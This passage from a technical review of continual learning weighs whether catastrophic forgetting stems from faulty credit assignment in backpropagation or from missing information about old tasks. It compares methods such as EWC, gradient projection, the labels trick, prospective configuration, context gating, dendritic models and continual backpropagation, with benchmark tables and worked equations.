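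These results require a lot of computation because every learning step repeats forward and feedback passes until the network settles, and de Haan and colleagues say that current implementations do not scale well to larger networks. There are also more settings to tune, including the controller's leak and the test for when the network has settled, and poor choices can make training slow or unstable. The stored diagonal Fisher becomes outdated as the weights change, as it does in EWC, even if the interactions that EFC adds stay current. The experiments on the two harder benchmarks trained only a shallow network on frozen features, so they provide little evidence about assigning credit through many layers.

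### Joint training as a counterexample

A more basic problem with the theoretical argument is that it also applies to joint training, which reached 98.2% on split MNIST. No penalty that depends only on the weights can cancel the interference from every new example, but joint training uses such a penalty. It adds the exact loss on the old task, $L_A(\theta)$, to the new task's loss. Once the old dataset is fixed, $L_A$ depends only on the weights, and its gradient does not depend on which new example the network is processing.

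Joint training does not cancel the interference from each example either. In the table of biases, it would leave the same kind of variation between an image of a 2 and an image of a 3. This does little harm because training takes many small steps, and deviations in opposite directions largely average out. A penalty can still work extremely well without cancelling the interference from each example. So the conclusion in step 6, that progress needs a different learning rule, does not follow from the earlier steps.

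The interference term can also be useful, because the network should give low scores to 0 and 1 when it sees a 2. Joint training makes the same adjustment, but training on images of 0 and 1 raises the scores for those digits again. In sequential training those images are gone, and an ordinary penalty poorly approximates their effect.

A weaker version of the argument is still defensible. The penalties used in practice are fixed, mostly diagonal, and accurate only near the old weights, so a learning rule that responds to each input may make better use of the same stored information. But this does not show that better penalties are useless. Liu and Chang, for instance, nearly tripled EWC's accuracy on ten class-incremental CIFAR-100 tasks by changing only how it computes each weight's importance.

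### Filtering gradients after backpropagation

Projection methods are a counterexample to the argument's conclusion that information about old tasks must be used before the update is computed, because they use it afterwards. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) multiplies the new gradient by a fixed matrix. Multiplying a batch's average gradient by this matrix gives the same result as multiplying each example's gradient and then averaging, so GPM filters the interference from each example separately without changing backpropagation.

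At the output layer, the interference gradient for an old class is the new image's features multiplied by $p_c$. A step in that direction changes the class's score on an old image only if the two images' features overlap. Projection filters out the overlapping part and keeps the rest. De Haan and colleagues claim that the whole interference term always lies in directions to which the old task is sensitive, but their proof overlooks that new images can have features that old images lack. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, likewise found that with frozen features, forgetting equals the interference that a new task induces on the old one, and that using separate parts of the network for the tasks can eliminate it.

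GPM scored 70.7% on MNIST digits learned one at a time, well above EFC's 51.4% on digits learned in five pairs. The networks and task sequences differed, so this does not prove that GPM is better, but GPM did avoid EWC's collapse while using ordinary backpropagation.

Both methods restrict updates in certain directions without identifying which parts are harmful, and useful learning may need those directions too. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* found that new gradients in deep networks tend to align with the directions to which old tasks are most sensitive. If so, a restriction strong enough to protect the old task will also block part of the update needed to learn the new one.

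An even simpler way to remove the interference term is the "labels trick", which calculates probabilities over only the classes in the current task, so the scores for old classes do not enter the loss. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) describes this trick and a related one, separated softmax, which uses one set of probabilities for old classes and another for new ones. Both work with ordinary backpropagation.

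*Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (Van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) tested the labels trick alongside several other methods that store no old images. AR1 corrects differences between classes in the size of their output weights and applies a modified SI penalty to the hidden layers. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) keeps an average feature vector for each class and one covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The generative classifier trains a separate model of each class. The networks had pretrained layers for only two of the four datasets, CIFAR-100 and CORe50, which consists of video frames showing ten kinds of object.

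| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 19.9% | 18.7% | 8.0% | 18.7% |
| EWC | 20.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% | 18.6% |
| Labels trick | 32.5% | 18.4% | 23.7% | 42.6% |
| AR1 | 48.8% | 24.4% | 20.6% | 45.3% |
| SLDA | 87.3% | 38.4% | 44.5% | 70.8% |
| Generative classifier | 93.8% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 70.8% |
| Joint training | 98.2% | 82.1% | 54.1% | 71.9% |

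The labels trick improved accuracy on three of the four datasets and made no difference on CIFAR-10, so the interference term does cause damage. But removing the term completely still left accuracy far below joint training. Part of the reason may be that the learning term can also overwrite features that old classes need. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the trick also removes the only pressure to distinguish new images from old classes.

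AR1's 48.8% on MNIST is close to EFC's 51.4%, well within the variation between EFC's runs. The experiments used different networks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a penalty combined with a correction to the output layer seems to achieve about as much as EFC while using far fewer computing resources.

### Missing data or faulty credit?

Replay gives the most direct comparison between the two explanations. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments on split MNIST, changing the learning rule without storing any data raised accuracy from 19.3% to 51.4%. Ordinary backpropagation reached 71.1% with 200 stored examples, about 0.3% of the training set, and 98.2% with all the data. Backpropagation assigns credit well enough when the loss includes the old tasks, but in sequential training it receives no error signal from them.

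A credit-assignment rule can use only what the network has kept. If nothing in the stored weights and importances records where the boundary between an old digit and a new one should lie, even a better rule cannot recover it, so this problem is distinct from credit assignment. Lesort and colleagues described it as the class-separation problem, and we would expect it to produce errors in both directions, as EFC does.

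The generative classifier shows that the missing information need not be old images. For each class, van de Ven and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. Classification was slow because the main results used 10,000 random samples to estimate how probable an image was under each model, but a single sample still gave 91.1% accuracy on MNIST.

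Van de Ven and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of network learns. An ordinary classifier learns how probable each label is for a given image. During the latest task, only the latest labels occur, so the data biases its estimates. A generative model learns what images with a given label look like, and the absence of other classes does not bias that. On this account, sequential training goes wrong because the network learns the wrong quantity, which a different rule for assigning credit would not change. SLDA's performance on CORe50 is consistent with this. It came within about one point of joint training by storing class averages for pretrained features, with no gradient-based learning after pretraining.

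Missing data also lowers accuracy in a way that has nothing to do with forgetting. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided image datasets at random into four parts, so that every part contained the same classes. They trained a network on the parts in turn and saved a copy after each one. They then trained a linear classifier on the combined features from all the copies, using all the data. The saved copies could not forget anything, but their combined features still gave lower accuracy than those of a single network trained on all the data seen so far.

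A small experiment with digits suggests why. The first task was to tell odd from even digits in clean images, and the second was to tell digits below 5 from the rest in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. Joint training produced features that did this better than the saved copies, apparently because the network learned to handle noise in a way that served both tasks. Training on the tasks separately does not push a network towards such features, however well it protects what the network has already learned.

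Replay partly restored this benefit on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. With 3% of the earlier images stored, replay did not consistently match the saved copies. With 15% it roughly matched them, and with 30% it closed half of the remaining gap to joint training. Distillation, which trains a network to match its earlier outputs or features, only matched the saved copies. Hess and colleagues do not claim that the effect is generally as large as catastrophic forgetting, and their saved copies only approximate a single network that forgets nothing. The effect cannot explain a fall to 20% on split MNIST, but it means that a learning rule that prevented all forgetting would probably still fall short of joint training.

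The quality of the representations might matter as well. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines whether forgetting is partly a side effect of poor representations, rather than an unavoidable result of training on tasks in sequence. A role for representations would fit the finding that pretrained image models forget less than models trained from scratch, although both learn by backpropagation.

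Missing information about old classes therefore explains the class-incremental failures better than faulty credit assignment does. The one good piece of evidence for the credit-assignment explanation is that EFC did far better than EWC with the same stored information. It is unclear which part of EFC was responsible, because De Haan and colleagues did not compare it with EWC using the labels trick, an ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the full Fisher matrix, or the controller without its preservation signal. If either of the first two matched EFC in the same network, the gain would not require a new way of assigning credit. If neither did, McCaffary's claim would have much stronger support.

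## Evidence from other learning rules and brain models

If McCaffary is right, a network that assigns credit differently should forget less even when it trains on the same data. The results for Equilibrium Fisher Control partly support this prediction, but the method relies on importances stored from old tasks. Researchers have also tried other learning rules, several taken from models of the brain. To judge them, we need to know where each rule gets its information about old tasks and whether the experiments measured forgetting.

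### Settling activity before changing weights

Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the neurons' activity changes as a result. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) proposed that the brain does the reverse. In their rule, called prospective configuration, activity first settles into a pattern that fits the correct output. The weights then change so that the network will produce this pattern by itself.

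"Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation" gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and go on expecting the smell. But both expectations depend on the same connection from the sight of the river to a hidden neuron. Backpropagation weakens that connection, so the next time the bear sees the river, its expectation of smelling salmon will also be weaker.

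Song and colleagues simulated this with one input neuron $x$, one hidden neuron $h$ and two outputs. They used a predictive coding network, which learns by reducing an energy:

$$E=\tfrac12(h-wx)^2+\tfrac12(y_{\text{sound}}-v_1h)^2+\tfrac12(y_{\text{smell}}-v_2h)^2$$

Each bracket is the gap between a neuron's activity and the activity its input would produce. During learning, the program fixes the input and both outputs at their correct values and adjusts $h$ until the energy stops falling. It then changes each weight in proportion to the gap at the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending neuron.

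The table assumes linear neurons, an input of 1, a learning rate of 0.2, and weights that all start at 1. With backpropagation, only the sound has an error. The update lowers $w$ and $v_1$ to 0.8 and leaves $v_2$ unchanged, so the expected smell falls to 0.8. With prospective configuration, the hidden neuron settles at 2/3. The expected smell is then too weak by 1/3, and this error raises $v_2$, which makes up for most of the fall in $w$.

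| | Expected sound (target 0) | Expected smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation, one update | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prospective configuration, one update | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Prospective configuration, three updates | 0.63 | 0.94 |

Prospective configuration learns more slowly than backpropagation here at the same learning rate, but by the time it has corrected the sound equally well, it has done less than a third as much damage to the smell. Song and colleagues measure this interference by the cosine of the angle between the actual change in the outputs and the direction of the target. For the first update in the example, the cosine is 0.87 with backpropagation and 0.99 with prospective configuration. In random networks with up to 25 layers of weights, the cosine for backpropagation fell as the networks got deeper, while the cosine for prospective configuration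 stayed much higher.

However, the smell survives only because the bear smelled salmon on the same occasion. If nothing had fixed the smell output, the hidden neuron would have settled at 1/2 and the smell output would have shown no error. One update would then have lowered the sound to 0.86 and the smell to 0.90, which is about four times the damage to the smell for almost the same progress on the sound. A task sequence is closer to this case, because the new examples do not contain the right answers to old ones. Song and colleagues describe their rule as reducing interference within a single association. They think it highly likely that the brain also uses other mechanisms to protect separate associations from each other.

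One test of prospective configuration used two tasks, made by splitting the ten clothing categories of FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 training images, into two random groups of five. A network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer learned both groups with the same five output neurons. Training alternated between the tasks every four updates, for 84 updates in all. Over ten random seeds, networks trained by prospective configuration forgot less of the task they had just left and relearned the current one better than networks trained by backpropagation. Each rule used the learning rate that worked best for it.

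This result shows a real advantage over plain backpropagation, but the experiment is a weak test of catastrophic forgetting. Training switched tasks after only 128 images, or four updates of 32 images each. Performance was scored by the average error on both tasks throughout training, so fast learning improved the score as well as retention. Song and colleagues did not compare their rule with EWC or replay in this test.

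The advantage was particularly large in another experiment, where Song and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs. That fits the bear example, since the training data still included correct answers for the five outputs that should stay the same. The rule needs more computation than backpropagation, because activity usually took about 60 steps to settle before each change to the weights. However, they cite later work that changes the weights during settling and comes close to the speed of backpropagation.

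### Limiting which weights receive credit

Context-dependent gating keeps ordinary backpropagation but restricts where it can act. Masse and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, sent every hidden neuron an extra signal that was unique to each task and left only a sparse set of neurons active. If $m_j$ is 1 when neuron $j$ is on and 0 when it is off, the neuron's activity is

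$$h_j=m_j\,\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}h_i\Big)$$

and the gradient for a weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}=e_j\,m_j\,\sigma'_j\,h_i$$

Here $e_j$ is the error signal that reaches neuron $j$, and $\sigma'_j$ is the slope of its activation function. A weight's gradient is zero unless both of its neurons are on.

Masse and colleagues tested gating combined with weight penalties on 100 permuted MNIST tasks in a row, far more than the usual ten, using two hidden layers of 2,000 neurons and 20 passes through each task's data. They also tested it on ImageNet split into 100 tasks. Gating alone and weight penalties alone were each only partially effective. According to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), gating alone is not competitive with Synaptic Intelligence, but combining the two outperforms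 other approaches.

A simple calculation may explain why gating and a penalty are both needed. Suppose each task switches on a random fifth of the neurons. A weight between the two hidden layers is then available to a task with a probability of $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, so each task can change 160,000 of the 4 million weights. Any other task can change only 4% of those, but the chance that none of 99 later tasks can change a given weight is $0.96^{99}$, or about 2%. Gating therefore keeps the overlap between any two tasks small, but over a long sequence most weights are still shared, and a penalty can protect them. Without gating, a penalty has to balance the new task against earlier ones on nearly every weight, at every task.

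With gating, someone must tell the network which task it faces, at test time as well as during training. Permuted MNIST is normally a domain-incremental benchmark, but the task signal makes it task-incremental, a setting where penalties already do well. Van de Ven and colleagues note that in domain- and class-incremental learning, gating needs a separate algorithm to identify the context, and that inferring the context has proved difficult. In class-incremental learning, identifying the context is most of the original problem.

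*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* describes a smaller experiment that bears on the credit-assignment argument. When a plain network trained on mixed examples from two tasks, gradient descent by itself assigned different hidden neurons to each task. When the network trained on the tasks one after the other, it forgot the first. The researchers then set the gating by hand, so that the task signal pushed each hidden neuron up in one task and down in the other, and the network no longer forgot. Backpropagation could therefore find the separation by itself when it had data from both tasks, but the researchers had to supply it when the tasks came in sequence.

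### Neuromodulators and the thalamus

Brains do not receive task labels from a researcher. One possible substitute is neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond and learn. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, built a loose imitation of this, published in August 2026. A small controller receives the current input together with a summary of each neuron's position and past activity. For every neuron it then chooses how to mix two sets of weights:

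$$w=\alpha_1\theta+\alpha_2\phi,\qquad \phi\leftarrow\beta\phi+(1-\beta)\theta$$

The main weights $\theta$ learn quickly, and their slow-moving average $\phi$ serves as a longer-term memory. Two further signals adjust the neuron's activation function and add an offset to its output. Backpropagation trains the controller and the main weights together, without task boundaries.

The mixture also changes how much credit each neuron's weights receive. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\theta$ is $\alpha_1$ times the gradient for $w$. If the controller sets a neuron's $\alpha_1$ to 0.1, that neuron's main weights get a tenth of the gradient on that example. NeuMoSync therefore distributes credit differently for different inputs, as de Haan and colleagues wanted, but ordinary gradients still determine how it does so.

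Razavi Rohani and colleagues compared NeuMoSync with ten methods, including EWC, on networks that ranged from two layers of 100 neurons to a ResNet-50. NeuMoSync did best on tests of continued learning, and its lead was largest when the network had to memorise arbitrary labels that changed with every task. They also report better "backward adaptation", meaning that the network readjusts efficiently to a task it has trained on before. Neither result measures retention directly, and a network that relearns an old task quickly could still have lost it completely beforehand.

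*AutoHebb*, from October 2026, departs further from backpropagation. Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, gave a network both fixed weights and plastic weights $P$. After each answer, a control network combines the feedback with the main network's own activity to produce a single number $m$, which plays the part of dopamine. The plastic weights then change by

$$P\leftarrow\lambda P+\eta\,m\,h_{\text{out}}h_{\text{in}}^\top$$

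where $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the activities on either side of the connections and $\lambda$ sets how fast old changes decay. If $m$ is zero, the network learns nothing from that trial. No error signal travels backwards through the layers.

In a typical task, the network learns the order of eight items from neighbouring pairs and must then rank pairs of items it has never seen together. AutoHebb outperformed competing learning models on such problems and on continual versions of them. But its fixed weights were set beforehand by gradient descent over many practice episodes, so backpropagation in effect produced the rule that replaced it. The tasks are also much simpler than image classification, and it is unclear whether a single modulating number could guide learning precisely enough in a large network.

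*A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference* describes an earlier model that gives a clearer picture of retention. The model combines a dopamine signal that responds to novelty with plastic inhibitory connections. It was tested at a small scale, on ten tasks of four images each. It recognised 80 to 90% of the MNIST images, and nearly all of the last four. With photographs of Lake Como, recognition declined gradually, from about 70% for the latest images to about 50% for the earliest, which is more like human forgetting than a collapse.

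The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, may supply the missing context. *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* proposes that it selectively amplifies the cortical connections a task needs. The review also argues against weight penalties as an account of the brain, because it is unclear how a synapse could compute its importance to earlier tasks. *Thalamic regulation of frontal interactions in human cognitive flexibility* describes a model based on a similar idea, in which thalamic signals multiply the strength of recurrent connections in a simulated prefrontal cortex. The model infers context from its current inputs, without a label. Adjusting the connections this way reduced forgetting in the model, but that is not yet evidence that the thalamus protects memories the same way.

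### Learning on separate dendrites

Gating whole neurons is wasteful if a neuron could be useful in many tasks. A neuron in the cortex receives most of its inputs on branching extensions called dendrites, and each branch can respond partly independently of the others. If learning is confined to one branch at a time, a neuron can take part in several memories using separate synapses for each.

Onasch, Miehl and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, modelled how inhibitory neurons could control this. Their study appeared in *Neuron* in August 2026. The simulated neurons store a memory as an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that become active together. Forming an assembly works as follows:

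1. Each context activates a particular pattern of inhibition, which releases some dendritic branches and suppresses the rest.
2. The balance of excitation and inhibition at a branch determines whether its synapses strengthen or weaken, and by how much.
3. A new stimulus therefore changes synapses on the released branches, while the suppressed branches keep their earlier connections.
4. In another context, the same neurons can join a different assembly through other branches.

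Miehl (2025) describes the central simulation as a recurrent network of 400 such neurons. *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from SyNergy, the research cluster of one of the researchers, reports that overlapping assemblies formed without erasing earlier connections and that part of a stimulus was enough to recall the whole. The model also linked assemblies across brain areas. In one task, it combined sights and sounds to identify letters and numbers, even when the visual stimuli were ambiguous on their own.

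The dendritic model improves on Masse and colleagues' scheme in how it handles neurons shared between tasks. In their network, when two connected neurons are both active in two tasks, both tasks use the same weight between them. The dendritic model lets each task use synapses on a different branch. But the number of branches is limited, so with enough contexts some branches would have to store several memories, which would again conflict. The model also relies on something else to supply the context. Its designers did not test it on the standard benchmarks, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of EWC or Equilibrium Fisher Control.

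The Transmitter's October news report *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'* (2026) notes that experiments still need to confirm the mechanism. The main assumption to check is that separate groups of inhibitory neurons signal context and control particular branches. Experimenters would also have to show that releasing a branch from inhibition lets its synapses learn, and that disrupting this control while an animal learns something new damages its older memories.

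Some evidence already supports the last link. *Emergence of Stable Synaptic Clusters on Dendrites Through Synaptic Rewiring* describes a mouse experiment by Cichon and Gan in which different motor tasks triggered electrical spikes on different branches of the same type of neuron. When a drug disrupted this separation, the mice could still learn the current task but got worse at one they had learned earlier. According to *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing*, such findings helped inspire EWC and Synaptic Intelligence. Those methods adopted the idea of protecting selected synapses but left out the branches that keep the tasks apart.

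The inhibitory part has less support. Wilmes and Clopath (2023) had already argued from simulations in *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma* that gating on dendrites allows large synaptic changes without making a network unstable. More recently, researchers imaged and manipulated neurons in mice that switched between easy and difficult tasks. According to NeuroCure's *Mechanism for flexible thinking and learning identified in the brain*, they concluded that the interaction between dendrites and interneurons, a class of cells that includes most inhibitory neurons, is central to flexible learning. This makes the model's components more plausible, but evidence about flexible learning does not show that they preserve old memories.

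### Utility and the loss of plasticity

Some rules decide what to change by estimating how useful each part of the network is. Continual backpropagation, which Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 2024, does this for hidden neurons. Alongside ordinary training, it keeps a running average for each neuron:

$$u_i\leftarrow\mu\,u_i+(1-\mu)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activity, the $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, and $\mu$ is slightly below 1. A neuron with an activity of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.2 contributes $0.5\times(0.4+0.2)=0.3$. At regular intervals the program gives a few of the least useful neurons fresh random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the new neurons do not disturb the output. It does not replace these neurons again for a while, which gives them time to become useful.

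This addresses loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new over a long sequence of tasks. Forgetting is a separate problem, because a network could learn its thousandth task as easily as its first and still remember none of the previous 999.

Continual backpropagation might even make forgetting worse. If a neuron is important for an old task but inactive during the new one, its utility decays towards zero and the program may reset it, because the formula doesn't distinguish such a neuron from a useless one.

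Utility-based perturbed gradient descent, which Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood designed to address both problems, works on single weights. A weight's utility is the rise in the loss if the weight were set to zero:

$$U_i=L(\theta\ \text{with}\ \theta_i=0)-L(\theta)$$

Computing this exactly for every weight would take too long, so the program estimates it from gradients and curvature. It averages the estimates over time and scales them to a value $\bar U_i$ between 0 and 1. The update is then

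$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,(g_i+\xi_i)(1-\bar U_i)$$

where $\xi_i$ is random noise. Useful weights hardly move, while useless ones follow the gradient and also receive noise, which helps to make them useful again.

The two-weight network from the start of the report shows a case where this rule protects an old task. After training on task A, the weights are $(0,1)$, and A depends only on $w_2$. Task B's loss is $(w_1+w_2-3)^2$. Setting $w_2$ to zero would raise this loss from 4 to 9, so $w_2$ has a utility of 5. The utility of $w_1$ is 0 because it is already zero. The rule therefore limits changes to $w_2$ and lets $w_1$ change, which protects A.

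If B's loss is instead $(w_1+w_2+3)^2$, a joint solution still exists, at $(-4,1)$. But the current loss is 16 and would be 9 without $w_2$, so the utility of $w_2$ is −7, and the weight that A depends on gets the least protection. The running average will still reflect the usefulness of $w_2$ to A for a time, but less and less as training on B continues. Utility on the current task protects old knowledge only as long as the new task also benefits from it, whereas EWC stores an importance for A that B cannot change.

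In Sequoia Capital's October 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, so the opinion carries weight, but he and Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually. They believe that because the world is far more complex than any agent, an agent must keep updating its approximations of it. Such an agent could not retain everything anyway, which may be why their work emphasises staying able to learn so much.

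The NeuMoSync experiments included continual backpropagation as a baseline. As its designers intended, its performance did not decline over successive tasks, although Razavi Rohani and colleagues describe that performance as low on memorisation tasks. They measured the average accuracy on each task while the network was training on it. On one of their benchmarks, the images stay the same and only their labels are shuffled. Without a task signal, the network cannot predict both the old and new labels correctly, so such a test cannot show whether a rule prevents forgetting.

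Testing Sutton's claim would require a sequence of new classes, no stored examples and a final test on the oldest classes without retraining. Utility estimates may help preserve features in that setting, but like EWC's importances, they do not record the boundaries between old and new classes.
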